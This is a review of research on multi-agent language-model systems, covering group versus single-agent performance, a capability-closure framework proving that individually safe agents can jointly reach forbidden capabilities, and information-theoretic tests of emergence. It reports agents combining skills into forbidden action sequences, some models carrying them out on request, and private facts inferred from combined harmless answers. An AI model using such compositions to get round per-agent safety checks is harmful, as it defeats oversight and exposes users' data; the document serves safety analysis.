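A group can also help when the task does not divide neatly, because each agent has less to keep track of. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a group around an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 orchestrator, with helpers that search the web, run code and read files. They compared it with a single 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent that used the tools directly. With step-by-step reasoning switched on for the orchestrator, the group scored the same as the single agent on GAIA, a test of general tool use (23.0% each), and higher on AIME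 competition mathematics (55% to 45%). It scored slightly lower on the three other tests.

A single 8-billion-parameter agent with the same tools is a better baseline for judging what the group added. It scored 21.8% on GAIA and 40% on AIME, so the group led by about 1 point on GAIA and 15 on AIME. Extra tokens can't explain the lead, because the single agent used around 19,500 per question and the group only 9,000 to 12,000. The AIME lead is less secure than it looks, because the scores are consistent with a set of 60 problems, where 15 points would be nine problems.

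Another possible explanation for the gain is better note-taking. The single agent reread its entire history at every step, while the orchestrator read a short summary of the results so far. A single agent could also keep such a summary, so a fair test would give both systems the same notes.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats the choice between one agent and several as a trade-off: a single agent gets worse as its context fills up, but a group loses something each time one agent hands work to another. As an invented example, suppose a job has 20 steps and a single agent with a crowded context gets each step right 96% of the time. It would finish 44% of jobs. Two agents with shorter contexts might get each step right 99% of the time and finish 82% of jobs, but if the handoff between them fails one time in ten, they would finish 74%. Ten agents with nine such handoffs would finish 32%,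 fewer than the single agent.

On a bookkeeping task, the paper measured both losses separately and used them to predict which design would do better. The prediction was correct, and the group's predicted success rate was within 9 percentage points of the actual rate. The predicted point at which the two designs would tie fell outside the range of the experiment, so it remains untested. The simple model also assumes that steps fail independently. If failures cluster on hard cases instead, the model underestimates the single agent's success rate.

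### Connected agents against unconnected ones

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams of agents with the same kind of agents working separately, on equal budgets. A budget for 80 agents, for example, allows either 80 separate attempts or eight attempts by teams of ten, with the best attempt counted in each case. The teams did better, even though they made only a tenth as many attempts. Several small teams also beat one large team that used the whole budget on a single attempt.

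This is good evidence that interaction can produce a gain that repeated attempts do not. But it assumes that someone can pick out the best attempt, which is possible for formal proofs, for example, because a computer can check them.

Cheap teams did less well against a stronger model. The same paper compared teams of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. On Carleson Formalization, a task in formal mathematics, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team. But the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents covers eight teams, and the best of those teams scored 52.0, against 47.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied little from run to run, so extra runs did not help it much. The teams beat five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks.

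The best-known case of connected agents is a search for software security flaws. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. The researchers compared this group with independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code to search.

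Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the connected agents found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 over 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories that the independent agents were restricted to. Within those directories, Anthropic considered the two groups' tokens per flaw comparable. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the connected agents' freedom to search elsewhere, which the independent agents could also have been given.

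The forum may still have helped, since the connected agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout. But they missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Isolating the effect of communication would require running 45 agents with the same instructions, freedom and budget but no forum.

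A count of flaws also differs from a success rate. The connected agents did not rely directly on one another's work, and a single agent looking in the right place could quite possibly have found any one of the 266 flaws. The result is evidence that the search was much more productive, which matters a great deal to anyone defending the software, but it is weak evidence that the group could find a kind of flaw that its members could not find alone.

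### Facts divided among agents

The hidden profile is the standard test of how well a group pools its members' knowledge. According to *Consilience* (2026), the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 to study how people do this. Suppose four agents have to choose between two offices. All of them know that the first is cheaper and closer to the station, but each also knows of a serious defect in it that the others don't. Anyone with all the facts would choose the second office, but an agent who goes by the shared facts will choose the first.

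Groups of people do badly at this. A 2012 meta-analysis found that they spend much more time on what everyone already knows and are much less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options and then voted. It ran 400 rounds per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. The agents in the less successful groups had all the necessary facts between them, but they did not mention the decisive ones or did not insist on them once the others agreed.

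In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version, the group beat a baseline but did worse than random guessing. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B each had part of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. After a debate, they were right 18.2% of the time. The baseline, a vote among 30 separate answers that used almost the same number of tokens, was right 1.0% of the time. A random guess would be right 25% of the time, and one copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

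The messages seem to have been part of the problem. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced them with messages about other questions, accuracy rose to 24.8%. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases. Most agents began with the wrong candidate, and one changed its mind only 4% of the time when its four partners agreed with it.

Sun and colleagues found the same weakness when two copies of a model each held half of a task, even without misleading shared evidence. They tested 11 models from seven providers on 32 tasks, including finding a path through a maze, with 50 runs per task. For comparison, a single agent received the whole task and could revise its answer once, to make up for the extra passes a pair gets by conversing. The weakest models lost about half of their single-agent score when working in pairs. The losses were largest on spatial tasks, where two agents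 may describe the same square with different coordinates.

The conversations went wrong in four main ways. Agents stated facts that neither of them had been given, failed to ask for information they lacked, answered before combining the two halves, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Adding a prompt instruction against each error recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the models evidently could do some of what they had failed to do.

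A pair of agents that solves a divided maze has an emergent capability relative to its members, but not relative to a single agent given the whole maze. Such groups are useful when the information has to stay divided, as with the two hospitals, but current evidence suggests that only the strongest models handle that situation well.

### Stronger models

A group of agents has less room to improve on a single agent when the underlying model is stronger. Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this rule correctly predicted whether the best group design would beat the single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The published version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection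 rule rather than a universal principle.

That caution is justified because the two benchmarks had only 20 tasks per combination, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 points in each score. Chance alone can also make groups look better where single agents score low. If a single agent and a group both really solve 50% of tasks, the group will seem to help when the single agent happens to score 40% and to do harm when it happens to score 60%.

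In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on simulated customer-service conversations. In a preregistered study, they ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. The group had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. Its output-token limit was based on the single agent's typical use. The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service type that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points in their main analysis. In two cases, the single agent scored low enough for the rule to predict a gain from using the group, but the group did worse by 13 and 22 points.

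With no token limit, the group at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did. But the group also had a design flaw. The orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the tools it was telling another agent to use, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. Their result is strong evidence against this group but weaker evidence against customer service groups in general.

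Stronger models are also better partners. Sun and colleagues found that the loss from working in pairs shrank steadily as models improved, and Mythos 5 did far better than the other models on hidden profiles. A strong model needs less help on tasks it can do alone, but it makes better use of help on other tasks.

Results with other recent models are also mixed. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams of Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than one agent under minimal guidance, because the lead agent rarely delegated. More specific instructions on how to work together brought a gain of 4 to 6 points, at almost twice the cost. Teams of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but did no better than a single agent, also at about twice the cost. Without a comparison to a single agent run at the same cost as the team, the gain for Opus could be due to the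 extra computation alone.

*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol design low-cost electricity systems for eight regions, both as a single agent and as a group of agents. The two designs cost the same in five regions, and the group's design was slightly more expensive in the other three.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) shows the sharpest contrast between two models. Its agents build a server for running AI models, and their score is in dollars per hour of computing. The budget and hardware were the same with and without helpers. When agents could use helpers but didn't have to, neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any. When they had to use them, Opus 5.5's score rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09.

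The difference seems to come from how the work was divided. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol rebuilt the core of the server. With helpers, it kept the standard design, handed out small repairs and reserved the graphics processors for itself. A different division of labour might have produced a much better server, so one failed arrangement is poor evidence that a group lacks a capability.

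## Can emergent capabilities be derived from a list of what each agent can do?

Running a group of agents shows what one arrangement achieved, but nobody can run every arrangement. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in all. It would take much less work to predict what a group could do from a list of what each agent can do and a list of how those capabilities combine. Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proposes a mathematical method for this.

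### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera treats each capability as a point and each way of combining capabilities as a rule. For example, if agent A has capability a and agent B has capability b, a rule might give capability c to anyone who has both. Mathematicians call such a rule a hyperedge, a link that can start from several points and works only when all of them are present.

The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything reachable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Here

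cl({a}) = {a}, cl({b}) = {b}, and cl({a, b}) = {a, b, c}.

The pair can reach c, and neither agent can reach it alone. In *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), a companion paper, Spera makes this the definition of emergence across agents. If the agents have capability sets A₁, …, A_N, a capability g is emergent when

g ∈ cl(A₁ ∪ … ∪ A_N), and g ∉ cl(A_i) for every agent i.

Spera states the definition for two agents and for commercially valuable capabilities, but it works for any number of agents and any capability.

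The financial report example needs about three rules:

- filings + document parsing → financial figures
- financial figures + market news + running code → trend analysis
- trend analysis + writing → report

Agent B can obtain the filings and the news, C can parse, D can run code, and A can write. Together they can get the figures, then the analysis, then the report. They can't produce the report if any one of them is missing, so it is emergent relative to the members.

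However, a single agent with all the group's capabilities has the same closure as the group, so no capability can be emergent in this sense relative to that agent. The definition's built-in baseline is each member as its designer equipped it.

### Why one-to-one links are not enough

Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph in which each link runs from one capability to one other. Such a graph cannot represent the rule that c requires both a and b. Any path that lets the pair reach c must start from a or from b, so the agent with that capability could reach c alone. Without such a path, the pair cannot reach c either. A graph whose points are whole sets of capabilities could represent the rule, but 12 capabilities already form 4,096 sets.

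This limitation matters for safety because two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, which is Spera's main theorem. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The example above proves the theorem when c is forbidden. {a} and {b} are each safe because the only rule needs both, but {a, b} is unsafe because its closure contains c. If all links are one-to-one, the union of two safe sets is always safe.

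The theorem implies that tests of individual agents, however thorough, can't guarantee that the group is safe. A bank relies on the same kind of rule when it requires two people to approve a large payment, so that neither can approve it alone.

Researchers had proved similar results before Spera. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites McCullough's proof that two systems can each have non-interference and lose it when connected. Non-interference is a security property under which nothing that privileged users do affects what other users can see. *AgentRFC* (2026) applies the same principle to the protocols that agents use to communicate. Spera claims only to be the first to prove such a result for combined capabilities.

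Some safety properties do hold when components are combined. *AEROS* (2026) describes an agent whose skills come from separate modules, while one central program checks every action against limits such as those for avoiding collisions, so the limits hold whichever module supplied the skill. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that verify properties such as memory integrity and tool use separately and then combine the results, though it finds that few systems address collusion between agents. Neither paper contradicts Spera. A central check can block a forbidden action that the program recognises, but it does not help when, for example, someone infers a private fact from two harmless answers.

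### Computing the closure

A program can find the closure as follows.

1. For each rule, record how many inputs are still missing.
2. Take an available capability and subtract one from the count of every rule that needs it.
3. When a rule's count reaches zero, add its outputs to the available capabilities.
4. Repeat until no unprocessed capability remains.

The time this takes grows at most in proportion to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of rules and *k* the largest number of inputs to any rule. With 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to four inputs, that is about 21,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. To find the emergent capabilities of 20 agents, the program runs once on their combined set and once on each agent's own set. It can also record which rule produced each capability, so others can check the derivation.

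Listing every minimal combination that reaches some target is harder. A combination is minimal if it reaches the target but no longer does so when any one capability is removed. Checking whether a given combination is minimal is fast. For a combination of ten capabilities, it takes 11 runs of the closure program, one with all ten and one with each left out in turn. Spera is therefore mistaken in stating that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known.

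The main difficulty is the number of minimal combinations. Suppose a target needs 20 components, each obtainable from either of two capabilities. Choosing one capability for each component gives 2²⁰ minimal combinations, over a million, from only 40 capabilities. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the framework into a simple logic-programming language and concludes that a program can list the minimal combinations in time polynomial in their number. This is practical for a few hundred combinations but not for trillions. An evaluator checking a particular group doesn't need the list, because one closure run shows whether that group reaches the target.

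The basic example also conflicts with Spera's claim that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns. Spera uses this claim to argue that picking the most useful addition at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain. But acquiring b gives an agent with no capabilities only b, while it gives an agent that already has a both b and c. c is emergent because of these increasing returns. A search that adds one capability at a time can therefore miss a dangerous pair, because neither capability looks important alone.

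### The telecom example

The companion paper applies the method to customer service at a telecom company, using 12 capabilities and six rules. This worked example includes no measurements from a running system. It projects a net value of $20.7 million a year, mostly from keeping customers and selling them more services. Two capabilities are forbidden: changing a customer's payment details and exporting account data in bulk. One rule makes the bulk export reachable for anyone who can read both billing history and payment records.

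Spera describes a billing agent, a service agent and a payment agent as safe individually, and shows that the billing and payment agents are unsafe together. But all three agents can identify a customer's request and look up the customer's record. Under the paper's own rules, identifying the request gives access to the billing history, and identifying the request and looking up the customer together give access to the payment records. Each agent can therefore reach the bulk export alone.

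The error also affects the proposed safeguard, which checks each session against a list of minimal dangerous combinations. Spera lists two combinations, but the rules imply five, including the two forbidden capabilities themselves. The safeguard would approve a session that could identify requests and look up customers, even though the closure of that pair contains the export.

Other pairs of agents in the same example do show emergence. An agent that can only read billing history and another that can only read payment records can reach the export together, but neither can alone. In a harmless case, a billing agent without customer lookup can open the catalogue of services, and a second agent can only check whether a customer is eligible for a service. Together they can start a new service for the customer.

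In both cases the agents have narrower permissions than those in Spera's main example. Restricting permissions is normally good security practice, but here it also makes the capability emergent, because an agent with broad access already has that capability on its own. The mistakes are at least easy to find, because Spera wrote out every rule. An informal argument that the same agents were safe would have been much harder to check.

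### How common joint dependencies are

Spera looked for rules with several inputs in 900 records of tool use from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one in 42.6% of the records. The rate was about 47% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. *Capability Safety as Datalog* later attributes the 42.6% figure to telecom sessions, but the data included none.

The figure doesn't measure how often emergence occurs in groups. Spera uses "emergent" more loosely in this paper, for anything that requires a rule with several inputs, even when one agent holds all of them. In the benchmark records, agents use several tools, and a group has no advantage on a step that needs the results of two tools over an agent that has both tools. Spera also chose collections of multi-tool tasks, where such steps are presumably more common than in agents' work in general.

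Wang and colleagues describe Spera's theorem as an existence proof that does not predict how often the problem arises, and they tried to measure that frequency. They studied 1,520 skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new instructions and tools, from a public registry called ClawHub. A scanner checked for eight basic capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, and for ten forbidden combinations of them. When scanned individually, 651 skills passed. These form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 22% of the pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

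Most of these were false alarms. People checked a sample of 200 matches and judged about 18% to be real risks, after weighting for how common each combination was. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the pairs are really risky, which is more than 8,000 pairs that checking skills one at a time would miss. The skills in each pair are installed in one agent, however, so the rate for pairs of separate agents could be quite different.

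They then tested whether models would carry out one kind of forbidden sequence when asked directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted it in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test, models complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials. Wang and colleagues conclude that the skills determine which sequences are possible, and that whether the agent attempts them depends on the model. But the control suggests that the agent could attempt the sequence with its built-in tools. A list that covers only the installed skills would then wrongly attribute the capability to their combination.

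### Who supplies the rules

The calculation is only as accurate as the rules people write for it. It can make a dangerous group look safe if a rule is missing, or show a capability the group doesn't have if a rule fails in practice.

Spera proposes learning the rules from records of past sessions, and estimates that 6,600 sessions would suffice for the telecom example, with 5% error and 95% confidence. The formula in the paper gives about 415,000, though it may well be too cautious. The main problem is that a combination that has never occurred leaves no record, and a learned list can have a low overall error rate while missing the one rule that matters. More data of the same kind would not solve this. Spera acknowledges that rare combinations are the most likely to be dangerous and may need deliberate testing.

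Rules can also predict capabilities that real agents don't reliably show. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided facts among several agents so that a questioner had to combine their answers. For example, one agent might know each customer's ID number, and another might know the ID number of a customer who bought a blood pressure monitor. The questioner, a Qwen3-32B model, received a correct plan for which agents to ask and in what order. The answer was always derivable, but when the combined information was harmless, the questioner got it in only 64% to 76% of cases. The failures include both mistakes and refusals by the agents.

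Evaluators therefore still have to run the group before they can count a capability as present at a stated success rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system over many rounds, because failures that arise from interaction often take time to develop. Closure does not represent time, but it could help evaluators choose which of a million possible groups to test first.

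### Chance, degree and number

In the basic framework, a rule either works or doesn't. Spera's extension gives each rule a probability of working when its inputs are present. If each of the three rules for the financial report independently works 90% of the time, the group produces a report in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of attempts. The group then has the capability if the required success rate is 70%, but not if it is 80%, although the report is in the closure in both cases. The main theorem still holds in this version, so two agents can each stay below a permitted level of risk but exceed it together.

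Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer when two inputs depend on the same uncertain step. Suppose a search finds the right filing half the time, and both revenue and profit come from that filing. An agent that needs both figures gets them 50% of the time, but multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. Spera's fast method for calculating the probabilities assumes such shared steps do not matter, and Spera notes that the exact calculation, which accounts for them, belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution.

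Degrees of ability are easier to include, because "extracts figures with 90% accuracy" and "extracts figures with 99% accuracy" can be separate points, each with its own rules. However, the number of rules grows quickly.

In this framework, two copies of an agent have the same closure as one, because a set contains each capability only once. The framework therefore cannot represent improvements from repeated attempts, voting or agents checking one another's work. For example, it would miss the danger from 50 unconnected copies of an agent that rarely succeeds alone. Much of the evidence for gains from groups involves effects of this kind.

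### When adding an agent removes a capability

Adding capabilities never shrinks a closure, so if a group can reach something, every larger group containing that one can reach it too. Spera proves that the framework cannot express a case where adding capabilities makes a group lose one it had.

Real groups lose capabilities in this way. In the Minecraft planning tests by Kim and colleagues, a single agent met the 50% threshold for the capability and a centralised group did not. Designers may also want a group to lose a capability. Patil and colleagues tested a defence in which agents voted on each question and any one of them could block the answer. The agents blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive questions, compared with as few as 31% when they reasoned separately without special instructions.

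The framework also assumes that using a capability never uses it up. If two agents share a budget of $100 and consider two purchases that cost $100 each, the closure contains both purchases, although the agents can afford only one. Petri nets, an older formalism that Spera discusses, can represent resources that run out.

A closure is therefore best read as an estimate of the most a group could do if every listed rule worked, nothing ran out and no agent got in another's way. Even then, it is an upper limit only on what the listed rules allow.

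### Whether a derivable capability is emergent

Calling c emergent may seem odd, because a short calculation predicts it. In the philosophers' terms from the beginning, c is resultant, like the shape of a circle, which follows from the positions of its points. Long chains of rules come slightly closer to Bedau's weak emergence, because a program has to work through them step by step. Deciding whether a set of capabilities is safe is P-complete, so dividing the work among many processors probably can't speed it up greatly. But the program applies the rules on the list and does not simulate the agents, so it can't reveal behaviour that appears only in a simulation.

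The definition is still reasonable for group capabilities, which need not be surprising. Predicting a capability helps safety because an evaluator can find a dangerous pair of agents before anyone connects them. The method helps much less with capabilities nobody foresaw, because the rules that lead to them are probably missing from the list.

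## How can information theory detect emergence across agents, and what has it found?

Researchers can also look for emergence without a list of rules, using records of what a group did. They measure how well the agents' behaviour predicts an outcome, such as the group's next error, and how much of that prediction depends on knowing about several agents at once. Mutual information alone can't show this dependence, because the same number of bits could come from one agent, from two agents that provide the same information, or only from the agents in combination.

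### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the total into four parts. For the outputs X₁ and X₂ of two agents and an outcome Y,

*I*(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn.

Redundancy (Red) is information about Y that each agent carries by itself. Unique information (Unq₁ and Unq₂) is information that one agent carries and the other does not. Synergy (Syn) is available only from the two taken together. None of these amounts can be negative. An agent's own information about the outcome is its unique information plus the redundancy:

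*I*(X₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁ and *I*(X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂.

Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin and record 0 or 1, and Y is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Someone who sees only one agent's result still faces even odds on Y. Neither result alone gives any information about Y, so there is no redundant or unique information. Seeing both results determines Y, so the full 1 bit of information they give together is synergy.

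Now suppose Y is a single coin flip and both agents copy it. Each agent alone carries 1 bit about Y, and the two together still carry only 1 bit. Neither agent adds anything to what the other provides, so the whole bit is redundancy, with no synergy or unique information.

Most cases are mixed. For example, a bank payment might go through only if two agents both approve it, with each approving half the time, independently of the other. The payment succeeds a quarter of the time, so the outcome has 0.81 bits of entropy. One agent's decision provides 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, because a refusal means the payment fails and an approval leaves a 50% chance that it succeeds. The three equations above are not enough to determine the four unknown parts, so one part needs its own definition. Williams and Beer define the redundancy by taking, for each possible outcome, the smaller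 of the two agents' amounts of information about it, and then averaging over outcomes.

| Outcome Y | One agent alone | Both agents | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two random bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A coin flip that both agents copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A payment that both must approve | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows are uncontroversial. For the payment, Riedl and Rosas also calculate synergy with a different measure, which is the most information anyone could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either agent's decision. It gives 0.31 bits instead of 0.50. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competing measures and finds that none is generally accepted.

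Before this work, researchers often measured synergy by taking the information that two agents carry together and subtracting what each carries alone. By the equations above, the result is Syn − Red, which is +1 for the exclusive-or and −1 for the copied coin flip. But Williams and Beer give an example with half a bit of synergy and half a bit of redundancy, where the subtraction gives zero. With three sources, the older measure cannot distinguish synergy from redundancy, because it gives +1 both when the outcome is the exclusive-or of all three and when all three are copies of it.

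### Emergence over time

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) applied the decomposition to systems that change over time, with the system's own future as the outcome. They consider a macro variable V, a quantity that describes the whole system and depends only on the states of its parts, such as a group's total error. V adds no information to the agents' exact states taken together, but it is emergent if it predicts something about the future that no single agent's state predicts. They call this causal emergence, although with observational data "causal" means only that V helps with prediction.

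One of their examples uses parity, meaning whether a count is even or odd. Ten agents each display a 0 or a 1. The display looks random in every round, but the number of 1s keeps the same parity from one round to the next 90% of the time. Someone who sees only nine of the agents can't predict the next round's parity better than chance, but the current parity of all ten gives 0.53 bits of information about it, as much as the poor connection carried in the earlier coin example.

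Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has an emergent macro variable exactly when its parts' current states have synergy, meaning that together they provide information about the parts' joint future that no part provides alone. Riedl and Rosas recommend testing AI agents in three ways that follow from this theory.

The pairwise capacity test measures the synergy between two agents' current states in predicting the pair's joint state some rounds later. The group's score is the median over all pairs (45 in a group of ten). The test doesn't require a macro variable, but it misses any pattern that involves more than two agents, such as the parity of ten agents' states.

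The unique-information criterion examines a chosen macro variable directly. V passes if it carries information about the agents' future states that none of their current states carries:

Un(V_t; X_{t+ℓ} | X_t) > 0,

where X stands for the states of all the agents, t is the current round and ℓ is the number of rounds ahead. This is the closest to the definition and the hardest to apply. Ten agents with two states each have 1,024 joint states, and any of these could follow any other, so a full description covers about a million transitions.

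The practical criterion avoids this problem by comparing V with one agent at a time:

Ψ = *I*(V_t;V_{t+ℓ}) − Σ *I*(X_{k,t};V_{t+ℓ}),

where the sum runs over the agents k. The first term is how well V predicts its own future. The sum adds up how well each agent's state predicts it. If Ψ is positive, V is emergent. The reasoning is easiest to follow with two agents:

1. V depends only on the agents' states, so by the data processing inequality it cannot predict the future better than those states together: *I*(V_t;V_{t+ℓ}) ≤ *I*(X_{1,t},X_{2,t};V_{t+ℓ}).
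2. Subtracting each agent's own information from both sides gives Ψ ≤ Syn − Red.
3. If Ψ is positive, synergy must exceed redundancy, and redundancy is never negative. So there is some synergy.

Rosas and colleagues tried this on the Game of Life, Bedau's main example of weak emergence. They let two self-sustaining patterns of living cells collide on a board of 225 cells. The types of pattern present before the collision helped predict the types that remained afterwards, and Ψ was 0.58 bits. On this definition, the patterns are emergent because they predict more than individual cells do, whether or not anyone could have found a shortcut to the result.

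### Why redundancy can make Ψ negative

A negative Ψ does not rule out emergence, because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that carries it. Suppose each of ten agents displays two bits. The first bit is the same for all agents and never changes. The second is random, except that its parity across the group never changes. Let V consist of the common bit and the parity. V predicts its own future perfectly, giving 2 bits of information. Each agent predicts the common bit but nothing about the parity, so the sum is 10 bits and Ψ is −8. The parity is as emergent as before, but Ψ is negative because the common bit is counted ten times.

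The same thing happened when Rosas and colleagues simulated a flock of ten birds, using the flock's centre as V. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled a slowly moving centre. Its position was easy to predict, but each bird's position also predicted it, so Ψ was negative. When the birds avoided one another strongly, the flock broke up, and Ψ was negative because the centre's current position barely predicted its later position. Ψ was positive only at intermediate levels of avoidance.

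The AI agents in a group are often copies of one model that read the same material, so their behaviour probably overlaps a good deal. Ψ will therefore tend to miss emergence in the kind of group that developers most often build.

### Synergy without interaction

A positive Ψ does not show that the agents influence one another. Suppose three agents each pick yes or no at random and then repeat the same vote forever, and V is the majority's choice. V predicts its own future perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. A single vote agrees with the majority 75% of the time, so it gives 0.19 bits about V's future. Ψ is therefore 1 − 3 × 0.19 = 0.43 bits. This synergy comes from the way the votes combine into a majority, since no agent ever reacts to anything.

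The pairwise capacity test can also find synergy between agents that ignore each other. Suppose two agents each flip a coin once and repeat the result in every later round. Their current states perfectly predict their joint next state, providing 2 bits of information, and each agent seems to contribute one of those bits by itself. But Williams and Beer's rule counts 1 bit as redundant because each agent supplies 1 bit about every joint state. The equations then leave no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) describes this as the "two-bit copy problem", in which the rule compares how much information the sources carry without checking whether it is the same information. This matters for groups of agents because the outcome in the capacity test is always the pair's joint future.

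Even when something links the agents, measuring synergy does not show what it is. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, reviews several ways the same statistical pattern can arise. Three parts may interact directly, or each may respond separately to a shared environment that the researcher has not recorded. Researchers generally cannot distinguish these cases from observational data without further assumptions or an intervention.

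To attribute synergy to interaction, researchers therefore need a null model that keeps each agent's own habits and removes only the influence between agents. Shuffling the rounds would not be enough for the three voters, because it would also destroy their habit of repeating themselves. If each voter's habit lasted several rounds and then changed, the real data would show more synergy than the shuffled data even though the voters were not interacting.

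### The number-guessing experiment

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of language-model agents. The agents played a guessing game that psychologists had already used with people. Each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn whether the total was too high or too low. They see their own earlier guesses but not anyone else's, and they do not know how many others are playing.

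The obvious strategy, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, fails if every agent uses it. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 73. They each guess 25, for a total of 250, then 12, then 6, which gives a total of 60 and is too low. They soon narrow the range to 7 and 8, but then alternate between totals of 70 and 80 because they all guess the same number. To reach 73, three agents have to guess 8 while seven guess 7. Groups of people reliably solve the game by settling into different roles, with some members reacting to the feedback more than others.

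In preliminary tests with 7,150 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Riedl varied the group's size and the randomness of the model's answers. Each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, and more randomness improved them. For the main experiment Riedl chose groups of ten, which seemed to be the hardest setting, and ran 200 groups under each of three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint.
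- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who loves classical music.
- The theory-of-mind prompt gave each agent a persona and also told it to consider what the others might guess and adapt to complement them.

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to reason about what others think. All three prompts kept the midpoint strategy as the main instruction.

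Riedl defined an agent's state as its guess minus an equal share of the target, and classified this difference as high or low. The macro variable V was the group's total error, also reduced to two categories. Riedl tested predictions one round ahead.

Riedl compared the results with several null models. One shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the group's total but broke any link between an agent and its role. Another reordered the rounds in blocks of two. Riedl describes this kind of shuffle as preserving each agent's own dynamics, but the detailed procedure moves all the agents' guesses together, so it breaks up any habit that lasts longer than a block. A group could score above this null model just because its agents tended to make several high guesses in a row and then several low ones.

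Riedl ran two further checks to address this weakness. The first removed steady trends from each agent's guesses. The second simulated agents that follow the midpoint strategy mechanically and measured how the real agents departed from them. Groups of these simulated agents win only when the target is divisible by the group size.

### What the tests found

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. On Ψ, about 3.5% of the 600 groups (about 21) were individually significant, meaning that shuffled data would score as high less than 5% of the time. Chance alone should produce 30. Yet when Riedl pooled all the groups with Fisher's method, which combines their *p*-values into one test, the result was significant at *p* < 10⁻¹⁶.

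This combination is odd, because a small effect in every group would normally push slightly more than 5% of them past the significance threshold. Fisher's method is also very sensitive to a few extreme values, so the pooled figure alone is weak evidence about the typical group. A separate test that does not depend on extremes gives better evidence. For each group, Riedl subtracted the median score of the shuffled data from the real score. With trends removed, the median difference was 0.07 bits, and it was above zero under all three prompts and in the comparison with the mechanical midpoint strategy. The typical group therefore scored slightly higher than its null models, but the effect was too small to establish emergence in any particular group.

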